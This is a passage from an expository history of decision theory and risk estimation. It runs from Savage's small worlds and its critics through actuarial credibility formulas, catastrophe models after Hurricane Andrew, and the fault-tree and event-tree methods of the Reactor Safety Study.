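He also worried that a small world could yield the wrong probability, because an outcome in the small world is itself a gamble in the grand world. Suppose a merchant thinks there is a 0.6 probability of a good harvest. In a small world with two states, a good harvest and a poor one, she can choose one of two tickets. One wins a ton of wheat if the harvest is good, and the other wins a ton if it is poor. But wheat will sell for $160 a ton after a good harvest and $240 after a poor one. The ticket on a good harvest is therefore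 worth 0.6 × $160 = $96 to her, and the ticket on a poor one is worth 0.4 × $240 = $96.

She therefore doesn't mind which ticket she gets, and Savage's method gives a good harvest a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.6. All her other choices among wheat tickets will also fit 0.5, so checking her choices for consistency inside the small world can't reveal the error. Using dollars as the prize would solve the problem here, but the value of a dollar also depends on events, such as inflation. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled by a small world whose choices were all consistent. But he admitted he could not give a practical test for detecting a misleading one, and he saw this as a reason for caution.

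### Binmore and Shafer on large worlds

Binmore reads Savage as restricting the theory to small worlds, and compares economists who apply it everywhere to people who use flat geometry on a round earth. His *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a small world as one in which you can always look before you leap, and a large world as one with some bridges that nobody can cross before coming to them.

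That goes a little further than Savage did. In his book, "utterly ridiculous" describes planning a whole life in advance, and he went on to say that people handle real problems by cutting them down to small worlds. He saw a small world as a simplification that someone makes, so even a business decision could become one. Whether his theory applies to a decision then depends on how good the simplification is, and he had no general way of judging that.

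Binmore also has an argument about where a starting belief comes from, which doesn't rest on Savage's wording. Suppose Alice gives a new product a 0.3 probability of succeeding. She thinks a market trial is as likely to go well as badly, and says she would raise her probability to 0.8 after a good trial and lower it to 0.2 after a bad one. These answers imply a present probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, not 0.3, so at least one of her numbers has to change. She can't use Bayes's rule, which updates a probability on new evidence, to work out which one. She has to think again about the product, the trial and how much she trusts her own reactions, and adjust her numbers until they agree.

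Binmore argues that nearly all the reasoning happens during this adjustment. Once Alice has thought through every piece of information she might receive and made her answers consistent, a single starting belief summarises all of them, and applying Bayes's rule only recovers the answers she has already worked out. But if something happens that she never considered, her starting belief doesn't cover it. Binmore gives the example of Isaac Newton, whom nobody would fault for failing to allow for a photon being in two places at once.

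A defender of Savage can add a state called "something I have not thought of" to Alice's table and give it some probability. This reminds Alice that her list may be incomplete, but it doesn't help her learn. To update, she has to know how probable the new evidence would be if that state were true, and she can't know that for an unspecified possibility. She can also draw up a new table after each surprise, as people do, but then the new probabilities come from fresh judgment and not from Bayes's rule.

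For such cases, Binmore proposed keeping the old probabilities and using them as limits on the new ones. Suppose a shipowner has considered only whether a ship will arrive on time (probability 0.7) or late (0.3). He then learns that pirates are seizing ships on the route and holding them for weeks. Any seizure would make the ship late, so its probability can't be more than 0.3, but his old beliefs allow it to be as low as zero. Binmore would value a bet on the seizure by some average of the two limits. This avoids inventing a probability for the seizure, but the limits are reliable only if the original probabilities are. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) describes other models in which concepts can change during learning.

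In the thirty years after Savage's book, experiments showed that people often break Savage's axioms. His defenders thought this irrelevant, because the axioms are about how people ought to choose. Cooke, for example, compares them to the rules of deductive logic, which people do not refute by reasoning badly. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) replied that the experiments do matter, because Savage's argument itself relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted. He thought that people construct their preferences, probabilities and small worlds while analysing a problem.

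Shafer regards an expected-utility analysis as "merely an argument" that compares the decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The comparison may or may not be convincing, and sometimes another argument is better. This criticism is more moderate than Binmore's because it does not rule out any sort of problem in advance. An insurer with 100,000 similar houses is very like a gambler who plays the same game many times. Alice is less like one, because a gambler already knows the rules and the possible results. The weakness of Shafer's view is that it gives no test for when the comparison is good enough. Savage had no test for a good small world either, so both accounts require judgment.

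### Arbitrary probabilities

Neither Savage nor Ramsey required a person to have good evidence for a probability. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argued that it can therefore be more rational to break the axioms than to follow them. They imagined a lecture called "Cydophines and Abordites" and asked how probable it is that all cydophines are abordites. A listener who has never heard either word could choose any number without contradicting herself. But she would have no reason to choose 0.5 over 0.7, and acting on the number would mean pretending to know something she doesn't.

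Gilboa and colleagues then turned to serious decisions. A public health official has to decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard programme for newborn babies. The vaccine prevents deaths from a virus but may itself cause some, and nobody knows either rate. Babies will die whatever he decides, and he will have to face their parents. They thought it would be irrational for him to pick probabilities arbitrarily and act on them. They thought the same of a government deciding whether to attack a country suspected of building nuclear weapons, when its experts disagreed and a 0.9 probability that the suspicion was right would lead to war but 0.2 would not.

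Gilboa and colleagues described two alternatives. The official can follow a default, such as common medical practice, unless he has good reasons to depart from it. Or he can choose the option with the less bad worst case. If the virus might kill between 10 and 100 babies a year and the vaccine between 20 and 40 (invented figures), he should add the vaccine, because 40 deaths are fewer than 100. The researchers admitted that neither method is perfectly rational, since defaults favour whatever people already do and the worst-case rule breaks the sure-thing principle. They concluded that a decision should be justified by evidence and consistent with the person's other decisions, and that sometimes no available choice is both.

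A subjectivist can reply that the official cannot avoid acting on a probability. If the vaccine is worth adding whenever the probability that it saves lives is above 0.2, then leaving it out is what somebody with a probability below 0.2 would do. This argument is a good reason to work out the threshold, but it doesn't show that the official believes anything in particular. An official who follows common practice can explain his decision to a parent without claiming to know the probability, whereas one who chose 0.15 arbitrarily can only cite that number.

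Another reply, from the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, is that breaking the sure-thing principle has strange results of its own, because it can make people avoid information. Suppose a voter thinks that the probability of the next American president being a Democrat is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, and otherwise expects a Republican. She judges every bet by its worst case. She owns a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and a Democrat wins, or if it lands tails and a Republican wins. The ticket has an even chance of paying whatever the Democrat's probability, so she values it at $50. If she sees the coin land heads, she holds a bet on the Democrat, which is worth $30 in the worst case. If she sees it land tails, she holds a bet on the Republican, which is worth $40. Her ticket loses at least $10 in value either way, so she would pay up to $10 not to see the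 coin.

Gilboa and colleagues had a partial answer. A Savage table that combines the coin and the election has four states. Wins and losses can be assigned to them in 16 ways, and the axioms require the voter to rank all 16, although she may only ever have to choose between four simple bets, on heads, tails, a Democrat or a Republican. Gilboa and colleagues thought that breaking the axioms on such an artificial list might be less irrational than making up a probability for the election. This argument doesn't help the voter if somebody does sell her the combined ticket. It is more convincing when a state has to describe the results of choices that nobody will make. An entrepreneur who starts a business in one industry will never find out how she would have done in another, so she can never learn which state in her table was the true one.

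In *Small worlds*, Chew and Sagi allow a person to have consistent probabilities within each of several small worlds but not across them. The voter could then have one set of probabilities for coins and another for elections. She could prefer a bet on the coin to a bet on the election even if she gave each a one-half probability of winning.

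## How actuaries combined past losses, models and judgment

The official deciding about the vaccine could follow common practice without naming a probability, but an insurer has to quote a price, and its prices must cover its losses over many customers. Actuaries, who calculate these prices, have therefore had to produce numbers even when they had few records.

### Halley's life table

The London bills of mortality that John Graunt used gave no ages at death and no total population, and many of the dead had moved to the city from elsewhere. The astronomer Edmond Halley obtained better records from Breslau (now Wrocław, Poland), where a clergyman, Caspar Neumann, had collected records of births and deaths, with ages, for 1687 to 1691. In *An Estimate of the Degrees of the Mortality of Mankind* (1693), Halley turned them into a table of how many people of each age were living in the city.

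Halley's table has 567 people aged 25 and 560 aged 26. He inferred that 7 of the 567 die within the year, so the odds that a person of 25 survives it are 560 to 7, or 80 to 1. The probability of death is 7/567, or about 1.2 per cent.

The same table gives the price of a life annuity, which pays a fixed sum every year until the holder dies. Halley valued each payment separately. At 6 per cent interest, £1 due in a year is worth £0.9434 today. A buyer aged 25 has 560 chances in 567 of living to collect it, so it is worth 0.9434 × 560/567 = £0.932 to her. The next payment is worth 0.8900 × 553/567 = £0.868. In general, if l(x) is the number of people living at age x and v is the present value of £1 due in a year, an annuity of £1 a year is worth

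v × l(x+1)/l(x) + v² × l(x+2)/l(x) + v³ × l(x+3)/l(x) + …

and so on to the end of the table. Halley's total at 25 was £12.27. The English government was then selling annuities for seven times the yearly payment, whatever the buyer's age. An annuity of £100 a year therefore cost £700, when by Halley's figures it was worth £1,227 to a buyer of 25 and only £532 to one of 70.

These calculations rest on assumptions as well as counts. The 560 people aged 26 were born a year earlier than the 567 aged 25, so they were not the survivors of that group. They can stand in for the survivors only if births and death rates stay the same from year to year and nobody moves in or out. Halley thought Breslau came close, because it was far from the sea and attracted few strangers. It had 64 more births than burials a year, and he supposed that the Emperor's wars might take the surplus.

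He also smoothed the counts. Very few people had died between the ages of 14 and 17, which he attributed to chance. He thought that twenty years of records instead of five would have removed such irregularities. He preferred a death rate of about 1 per cent a year for the young, partly because he had heard that boys at Christ's Hospital, a London school, died at about that rate.

An English annuity seller also had to assume that English buyers would die at the same rates as people in Breslau. Halley admitted that some places are healthier than others, but pointed out that about one person in thirty died each year in Breslau, as William Petty had calculated for London. This is weak support, because two cities with the same overall death rate can have different rates at each age. People with £700 to spare may also live longer than Breslau's poor linen workers. A company can address this problem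 by keeping records of its own customers, as the insurer of von Mises's Mr. X did.

### One factory and its class

A large life insurer soon has records of many deaths, because everyone dies. Most buildings never burn down, so an insurer learns almost nothing about a particular building's risk from ten years without a fire. Fire insurers therefore have to rely on the class rates and inspectors' adjustments that Knight described.

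When American states introduced compulsory compensation for injured workers in the early twentieth century, insurers had almost no American records from which to set prices. As the records grew, a large factory could have enough accidents for its own record to be informative, and that record often implied a different price from the rate for its class. In *The Theory of Experience Rating* (1918), the actuary Albert Whitney discussed a machine shop in this position. An insurer can safely rely almost entirely on the shop's own record if the shop is very large, but should charge something close to the class rate if it is small, because a bad year may be only bad luck. Whitney admitted that most class rates were also uncertain because they were based on too few accidents, and that actuaries had often filled the gaps with judgment.

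His solution was a weighted average, which actuaries call a credibility formula:

premium rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × class rate, where Z = n/(n + K).

Here n measures how much experience the shop has had, and K determines how quickly its own record gains weight. Suppose a shop's accidents have cost 8 per cent of its wage bill over three years, while the average for machine shops is 4 per cent. If n is 3 and K is 9, Z is 3/12 = 0.25, and the premium rate is 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5 per cent. A different K would give the same shop a different premium rate.

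| Years of records (n) | Rate if K = 3 | Rate if K = 9 | Rate if K = 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| 9 | 7.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| 27 | 7.6% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

Measuring n in years is a simplification. Whitney measured it by the losses expected from the shop at the class rate, so three years of records got more weight for a shop with 1,000 workers than for a shop with 20.

### Where K came from

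Theory gives K a definite meaning. The average of a shop's results over n years can miss its true rate because of luck. If S² is the variance of its results from year to year, the variance of this error is S²/n. The class rate can miss the shop's true rate because shops differ, and the variance of that error is σ², the variance of true rates within the class. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its error variance gives

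Z = (n/S²) / (n/S² + 1/σ²) = n/(n + S²/σ²),

so K = S²/σ². If a shop's yearly results typically vary by 6 percentage points, and the true rates of different shops by 2, then K = 36/4 = 9. If all machine shops were equally dangerous, σ² would be zero, and the insurer should ignore the shop's own record.

Whitney had no measurements of σ², which he called "the most difficult question of all". The committee behind his paper tried several rules for it and compared the resulting premiums with what experienced underwriters thought reasonable. The rule that worked best needed extensive tables. The committee instead followed a suggestion from its chairman, W. W. Greene, and treated K as a constant, with one value for deaths and permanent total disabilities and another for lesser injuries. Whitney wrote that "in practice K must be determined by judgment".

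A companion paper by Michelbacher, *The Practice of Experience Rating*, nevertheless claimed that the theory had "narrowed the application of judgment". That seems right, because underwriters and actuaries had previously argued over each element of a rating plan, and now they had to agree mainly on K, which they applied to every shop. However, the match between the formula's premiums and the underwriters' opinions was not independent evidence for the formula, because the committee had used those opinions to choose it.

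### Bailey's defence of prior knowledge

Three decades later, Arthur Bailey reported in *Credibility Procedures* (1950) that actuaries still chose all these values by judgment and could defend the formulas only by showing that they worked. Trained statisticians found the formulas especially hard to accept. Bailey complained that the textbook methods of the time treated everything an actuary knew before seeing the data as worthless. He thought only actuaries had organised a "revolt against discarding all prior knowledge".

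One such method, maximum likelihood, chooses the rate that makes the observed record as probable as possible. For a shop that has had no accidents, that rate is zero. Bailey called the method suicidal for an insurer, because the most likely result is often no loss at all, and the premium would then include nothing for losses.

He showed that in several standard cases the credibility formula gives the same answer as Bayes's rule when the actuary starts with a spread of possible rates. The two doctors who disagreed about a new treatment were using the formula without knowing it. Ada gave the patients' record a weight of n/(n + 2) and the remaining weight to one half, while Ben gave the record n/(n + 20) and the remaining weight to 90 per cent. K, which is 2 for Ada and 20 for Ben, is the number of patients needed for the record to count as much as the starting belief.

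Bailey accused Whitney of contradicting himself by assuming a known distribution of hazards and then using a version of Bayes's rule that treats all possibilities as equally likely. That charge seems too strong, because Whitney assumed equal likelihood for the true average of the whole class and still assumed a bell-shaped spread of shops around that average.

The Casualty Actuarial Society invited Richard von Mises to comment on Bailey's paper. Von Mises (1950), in *Discussion of Papers Read at the May 22, 1950 Meeting*, welcomed the use of Bayes's rule but insisted that a starting probability with a numerical value is "a frequency limit like any other probability". In the same discussion, the mathematician John Freund explained how a starting probability could be a frequency. A shop's true rate is a fixed number, so a probability for it makes sense only if one places the shop in a reference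 class of similar shops.

On this reading, σ² describes how machine shops really differ, and an actuary who guesses its value could correct the guess with better records. Von Mises accepted reasonable estimates where the frequencies were not exactly known, provided one worked out how much the uncertainty affected the result. He could therefore accept judgment as a basis for a probability while still denying that probability means degree of belief.

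In his 1966 talk *Experience Rating and Credibility*, the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann discussed the Swiss car insurance tariff, which based each driver's premium on his own record. New drivers started at grade 9 of 22, rose three grades for each accident and fell one for each year without an accident. Bühlmann argued that nobody can design such a scale sensibly without knowing how risk is distributed among all drivers. An insurer with enough data can find this out by analysing its customers. Otherwise, he thought, it should use "informed underwriting judgment" and say what it believes the distribution to be.

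Bühlmann knew this might seem unscientific. He replied that insurers had always used subjective judgment, for example about death rates in old age and about unusual risks, and had made more successful decisions when they expressed it than when they withheld it. He offered no figures for this claim. He also noted that Bailey and de Finetti, two of the earliest advocates of subjective assessments, came from insurance.

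In an article with the same title, Bühlmann (1967) contrasted this approach with the classical one, in which the actuary assumes a homogeneous group and looks for a single rate that suits everyone in it. He wanted a method that did not require homogeneous classes, and considered the claims of many risks over several years. An actuary can estimate K from such records. With five years of results from 200 machine shops, for example, the actuary can calculate S² from how much each shop varies around its own average, and σ² from the differences between the shops' averages, less the part due to chance. K is then a frequency estimate, though someone still has to decide which shops belong together. Without such records, the actuary must again choose K by judgment.

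### How a catastrophe model works

Whitney's theory assumes that accidents happen independently, and he noted that this excludes catastrophes. His committee left out the part of any catastrophic loss above a certain amount. Fires usually damage one house at a time, but a single hurricane can damage half of the houses an insurer covers. The worst hurricanes are so rare that a few decades of claims may include none.

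A catastrophe model calculates these losses from their parts, as the engineer did for the pump and as safety engineers do with fault trees. First, a computer generates thousands of years of imaginary storms, using past hurricanes as a guide to how often storms form, how strong they are and where they go. The model then calculates the hazard, which is the wind speed at each insured building, from each storm's path, size and strength. To estimate damage, it uses a curve for each type of building that gives the share of its value lost at each wind speed. Finally, the model applies the terms of the policies to find the insurer's loss and adds up the results.

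Suppose an insurer covers $1 billion of identical houses in one coastal county, and each owner pays for damage up to 1 per cent of the house's value. A toy model with four storms and invented figures might look like this.

| Storm | Chance in a year | Wind at the houses | Share of value destroyed | Insurer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, direct hit | 1 in 20 | 90 mph | 2% | $10 million |
| Strong, passing offshore | 1 in 50 | 100 mph | 4% | $30 million |
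| Strong, direct hit | 1 in 100 | 130 mph | 20% | $190 million |
| Extreme, direct hit | 1 in 500 | 165 mph | 60% | $590 million |

Multiplying each loss by its chance and adding the results gives an average of $4.18 million a year. Nearly three-quarters of this comes from the two worst storms. An insurer with 30 years of claims has about a 70 per cent chance of having seen neither of them. If it has seen neither, the average loss in its records would be around $1.1 million, and it would charge about a quarter of what it needs.

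A catastrophe model produces estimates that depend partly on frequencies and expert judgment. The chance of a weak storm comes mostly from counting past storms. The chance of an extreme one may come from a curve fitted to weaker storms, because history may contain no example. The model calculates wind speeds from physics, but its damage curves depend on past claims and on engineers' opinions about buildings that have not yet been through a strong wind.

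### Hurricane Andrew

Before 1992, many American insurers estimated hurricane losses mainly from past claims, projections and underwriters' judgment, according to Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026). Karen Clark, who had founded the modelling firm Applied Insurance Research in 1987, argued that simulation would give a more realistic picture of rare, very large losses. Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, could not easily check insurers' estimates. A broker told Business Insurance, in *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022), that reinsurers had worked with insured values for whole states and knew little about where the properties were.

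Hurricane Andrew struck south Florida on 24 August 1992, 17 years after the last major hurricane to reach the state. The industry had based its worst case for Florida on Hurricane Hugo, which struck South Carolina in 1989 and cost insurers about $4 billion, according to *Remembering Hurricane Andrew 20 Years Later* (PropertyCasualty360, 2012). Within hours of Andrew's landfall, Clark's firm estimated an insured loss of about $13 billion. The firm's own account, by Churney and Ma, describes widespread disbelief at this estimate. Three weeks after the storm, *Hurricane Iniki Adds to Burden Of US Insurers* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1992) still gave an estimate of $7.8 billion.

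The final figure for Hurricane Andrew was $15.5 billion, and eleven insurance companies became insolvent, according to AIR Worldwide's *Twenty-Five Years After Hurricane Andrew, AIR Analyzes the Impact*. PropertyCasualty360 (2007) reported that the failed companies left nearly 25,000 unpaid claims worth $500 million. One executive had thought his agents were doing a splendid job as the premiums came in, but his company then paid out more than it had made in the previous 20 years, according to a recollection in PropertyCasualty360 (2012).

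Reinsurers and then ordinary insurers soon adopted catastrophe models. The $13 billion estimate was much better than the alternatives, but Clark's firm made it after landfall, so it tested the model's calculations of wind, damage and loss, not its estimate of the yearly chance of such a storm. Clark (1992), in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, insisted that Andrew was neither a freak nor the "Big One". She may well have been right, but one storm could not confirm how often to expect such storms.

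### What actuaries must disclose

American actuaries work under standards from the Actuarial Standards Board that set out principles for what an actuary should consider, document and disclose. The standards never replace professional judgment, according to *The Life of an ASOP* in The Actuary, and actuaries show that they have complied mainly through disclosure.

The Actuarial Standards Board's standard on credibility, *Credibility Procedures* (2013), has sections on professional judgment, the uniformity of the data and disclosure. The board revised the draft to clarify the "continued need for professional judgment", according to the history in its *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 25*. Nearly a century after Whitney, choosing a credibility method still required judgment as well as mathematics.

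Catastrophe models created a further difficulty because actuaries were relying on other people's science. The Actuarial Standards Board's first standard on the subject was *Using Models Outside the Actuary's Area of Expertise*. Its introduction noted that most actuaries thought these models might be more realistic than the latest 20 to 50 years of losses, but that most were not experts in what the models were based on. The present version, *Catastrophe Modeling*, covers choosing and evaluating a model as well as using one, and has sections on whether historical data apply and on validating the output. The board also added a requirement that actuaries disclose how much they relied on experts.

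One way to validate a model is to compare it with others, though models built from the same storm records can share mistakes. In *The Use of Catastrophe Model Results by Actuaries* (2015), Australia's Actuaries Institute expected most actuaries to depend on the work of others, but said they may also need their own judgment when they prepare the data, run the model and interpret the results.

To show how much the price depends on an expert's figure, somebody has to change the figure and recalculate. Disclosing that an expert supplied it is not enough. If the meteorologists in the toy model thought the extreme storm had a 1 in 250 chance instead of 1 in 500, the average yearly loss would rise from $4.18 million to $5.36 million.

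## How safety engineers estimated failures that had never happened

Hurricane modellers had many past hurricanes to study. In the mid-1970s, engineers who wanted to know how often a nuclear reactor's core would melt had about 200 reactor-years of American commercial operation (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), during which no core had melted. If a core melted once every 67 reactor-years on average, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of 200 reactor-years without a melted core. The record therefore made rates much above 1 in 67 per reactor-year unlikely, but engineers could not use it to tell a rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in a million.

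In a 1981 essay that Kunreuther (1982) reprinted in *Risk*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg explained why waiting for more data would not solve this. Nobody can build enough reactors or DC-10 airliners to observe how often they fail when the failures are so rare, or run an experiment large enough to see what a very low dose of radiation does. Weinberg pointed out that experiment, the most powerful method science has, is unavailable in "exactly those instances where public policy most demands assessment of risk". He called such questions trans-scientific, because people can ask them in scientific terms but cannot answer them with scientific methods.

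One way to estimate the probability of a failure that has never happened is to ask experts. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated, for the US Atomic Energy Commission, that a sudden loss of cooling water could kill 3,400 people if the emergency cooling and the containment building also failed. The commission polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. It admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of the probability. Engineers later tried to calculate the probability instead, using the failures of parts that break often enough to count.

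### Fault trees and two backup pumps

The earlier calculation for the standby pump was a small fault tree. An engineer starts with the failure she is worried about, called the top event, and works back through its possible causes. Where any one of several causes would be enough, she joins them with an OR gate and adds their probabilities, if they are small. Where several things must go wrong together, she joins them with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities. She stops when she reaches failures that have records. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method for missiles in 1962, and the American Nuclear Society notes that early probability estimates made with it could be badly wrong.

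The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) gives a simple example. A reactor's safety systems run on alternating current, and the controls that switch it on need direct current. Losing either disables the systems, so if each fails with probability 1 in 1,000, the probability of losing power is about 2 in 1,000. If there are too few records of lost alternating current, the engineer estimates its probability from the failures that cause it. Alternating current fails only if the public grid and the station's own diesel generators both fail, and records exist for each.

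AND gates easily produce very small probabilities. Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps, and each fails to start once in 100 demands (all figures in this example are invented). If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 demands. But the same technician may have set both pumps wrongly, or both may have bearings from one bad batch. Engineers call these common mode failures. Suppose 5 per cent of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both pumps at once. Both pumps then fail from a shared cause with probability 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 5 in 10,000. They both fail from separate causes with probability (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00009, or about 0.9 in 10,000. The total is about 6 in 10,000, six times the estimate that assumed independence.

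| Share of failures that strike both pumps | Coincidences per 10,000 demands | Shared failures per 10,000 demands | Total per 10,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 10.0 | 10.8 |

So the answer depends mostly on the share, which is the hardest figure to measure. In 1,000 demands on the pair, each pump would fail about ten times, but the engineer should expect only 0.3 double failures if the share is 2 per cent and 1.1 if it is 10 per cent. A record that short is hardly enough to distinguish the two. She can pool records from other power stations if she thinks their pumps are similar enough, which is the reference class problem again. If she can't, she has to judge the share, and the result then depends mainly on her judgment, even though the calculation looks like pure arithmetic.

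The share of failures that strike all the pumps together also affects what the owner should buy. If failures were independent, adding a third pump would cut the probability of losing all of them from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. If the share is 5 per cent, a third pump cuts that probability only from 5.9 to 5.0 in 10,000. Buying the second pump from a different manufacturer and putting it in a different room may reduce the risk more.

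### Event trees

A fault tree gives the probability that one system fails. To find out what happens to the reactor, engineers draw an event tree, which starts with something going wrong and branches according to whether each safety system works or fails.

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive material in it continues to decay. If a large cooling pipe breaks and nothing replaces the lost water, the fuel melts. Suppose a reactor has such a break once in 1,000 years. Replacing the water then requires electric power, which fails with probability 2 in 10,000, and at least one of the two backup pumps. If the fuel melts, sprays can wash much of the radioactive material out of the air inside the containment building, but they fail once in 100 times.

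| After the pipe breaks | Result | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| Power and at least one pump work | Core stays cool | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Power works, both pumps fail, sprays work | Core melts, sprays clean the air | 6 in 10 million |
| Power works, both pumps fail, sprays fail | Core melts, no sprays | 6 in 1 billion |
| Power fails, so pumps and sprays cannot run | Core melts, no sprays | 2 in 10 million |

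Three systems that can each work or fail give eight combinations, but only four rows matter, because the sprays make no difference if the core stays cool, and neither the pumps nor the sprays can run without power. An engineer who overlooked this connection and treated the three systems as independent would multiply the probability of the break by all three failure probabilities, and get about 1 in a trillion for the last row. The true figure is more than 100,000 times higher, and that row accounts for nearly all the risk of a melted core with no sprays.

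In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981), William Vesely and three colleagues called these two directions of reasoning inductive and deductive. An inductive analysis, such as an event tree, assumes a particular fault and works forward to its effects. A deductive analysis, such as a fault tree, assumes that the system has failed and works backward to the causes. Neither word describes the evidence behind the numbers. The fault tree for the pumps is deductive in the handbook's sense even though the figure of 1 in 100 comes from counting past failures, which most people would call induction. Similarly, an event tree for an accident that nobody has ever seen is still inductive.

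### The Reactor Safety Study

The Atomic Energy Commission began its study of reactor accidents in 1972 and put Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in charge. The study took three years, sixty people and about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the work in 1975. It describes the resulting report, WASH-1400, as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, which computes accident probabilities from the failure probabilities of parts.

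Rasmussen's team distinguished two ways of finding a probability, much as Bernoulli had. For frequent events such as car crashes, people can use past records, as insurers do. For events too rare to have occurred, they can sometimes break the event into more common ones. For example, they can calculate that the probability of tossing fifty heads in a row is about one in 10¹⁵, even though nobody has done it. When an event can't be broken down, people can sometimes extrapolate. If a river has risen 35 feet above its normal level, its flood records may support an estimate for 40 feet. The team warned against extrapolating from the same records to 50 feet, or to a 40-foot flood a thousand years from now, because the climate and the landscape may change.

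Rasmussen at first intended to use fault trees for everything. They proved poor at tracing how several safety systems affect one another, so the team adopted event trees, which businesses already used to plan decisions. The event trees defined thousands of possible accidents. The team analysed many of them with deliberately pessimistic assumptions, then reanalysed more carefully those that still looked important. The team treated each system as either working or failed, and each core as either intact or wholly melted.

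A few hundred reactor-years of operation were not enough to provide most of the failure rates for valves, pumps and switches, so the team took them mainly from other industries. These included coal- and oil-fired power stations and chemical plants, where similar parts work in similar conditions. Parts in those plants are not exposed to the radiation and hot steam of a reactor accident, so specialists judged how much more often they would fail in one, and the team raised the rates to match. It also added rates for human mistakes and for errors in testing and maintenance, which often mattered more than broken equipment.

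Most of these rates were uncertain by a factor of 10 or 100, and a few by a factor of 1,000. A computer drew a value for each rate from its range, calculated the probability that the system would fail, and repeated this many times. The spread of the results showed how uncertain the final figure was. Rasmussen's team thought wide ranges mattered less here than in comparisons of two designs, because an answer ten times too high or too low could still show that a danger was small.

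Earlier analysts had usually calculated failure rates far lower than those engineers saw in practice, and the team knew that this was partly because the earlier analyses had neglected connections between failures. It looked for these connections in both kinds of tree and also used what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's appendix on the subject calls bounding techniques. For the two backup pumps, the limits on the probability that both fail would be 1 in 10,000 if they fail independently and 1 in 100 if they always fail together. The team usually took the geometric mean of the two limits, which here is 1 in 1,000. This is a convenient way to choose a number between the limits, but no evidence about pumps favours 1 in 1,000 over 3 in 10,000.

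Using this method, the team estimated the probability of a melted core at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 a year for the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980. It had studied only two power stations in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. It also concluded that a melted core would usually kill nobody, because large numbers of deaths would require a large release of radioactive material, unfavourable weather and a big population nearby. The worst case it reported was 3,300 early deaths, with a probability of about one in a billion per reactor-year. The experts polled in 1957 had judged a disaster of about that size to be roughly a thousand times more likely. The two estimates are not for exactly the same event, but the gap is so large that anyone relying on the model had to trust it over the earlier opinion, and no accident had happened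 that could show which was right.

The study's summary compared its results with the records of other disasters. It gave the rate of air crashes killing 100 or more people as one in two years, and the rate of reactor accidents killing that many as one in 100,000 years. The first figure came from counting past crashes and the second from a model, but both appear in the same table. The accompanying charts gave the reactor probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction, and those of the largest recorded disasters a factor of five upward and 20 downward. It is hard to believe that anyone knew the rate of accidents that had never happened more precisely than the rate of disasters on record.

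Rasmussen's team declined to estimate the risk of sabotage, though many people had asked it to, because it found no convincing way to put a probability on an attack against any target. The team still said it believed reactors would be difficult to sabotage in a way that harmed many people. The figure of 1 in 20,000 therefore covers only accidents.

### The Lewis review

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later had a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis review the study. The group reported in September 1978 that event trees and fault trees were sound tools and that the commission should use them more. But it could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high, because operators might rescue a reactor in ways that nobody had modelled, or too low, because the study missed some accidents and treated common mode failures poorly. It did conclude that the study had "greatly understated" the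 uncertainty in its probabilities. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

One source of false precision is treating the uncertain failure rates of two identical pumps as independent. Suppose engineers think it equally likely that pumps of this make fail once in 1,000 demands or 19 times in 1,000. The average is 10 in 1,000, and squaring it gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 that both pumps fail. But because the pumps are of the same make, they are either both good or both bad, so the probability is actually the average of 1 in a million and 361 in a million, or about 1.8 in 10,000. A computer that draws a separate rate for each pump will often pair a good pump with a bad one, and so will understate both the average and the spread.

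Drawing random values also cannot account for accidents that nobody put in the tree. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* points out, for example, that someone who knows the probability that an electrical system will fail does not have an overview of everything else that could go wrong with it, such as fires. Rasmussen's team had admitted that nobody could prove its list of accidents complete, but it thought a serious omission unlikely because it had searched systematically and because only melted fuel could release much radioactive material. This is a good argument that the danger lies in melted fuel, but it does not show that the team had found every way the fuel could melt.

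The Electric Power Research Institute, which the American electricity industry funds, replied that the study may have understated its uncertainties, but not necessarily by much. Neither the institute nor the Lewis group claimed to know the core-melt rate. They disagreed about how far to trust the range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 that a factor of five allows.

### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

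The study formally defined risk as frequency multiplied by consequence, so an accident that kills one person every year carries the same risk as one that kills 10,000 people every 10,000 years. Rasmussen's team observed, however, that the public tolerates the first far more readily.

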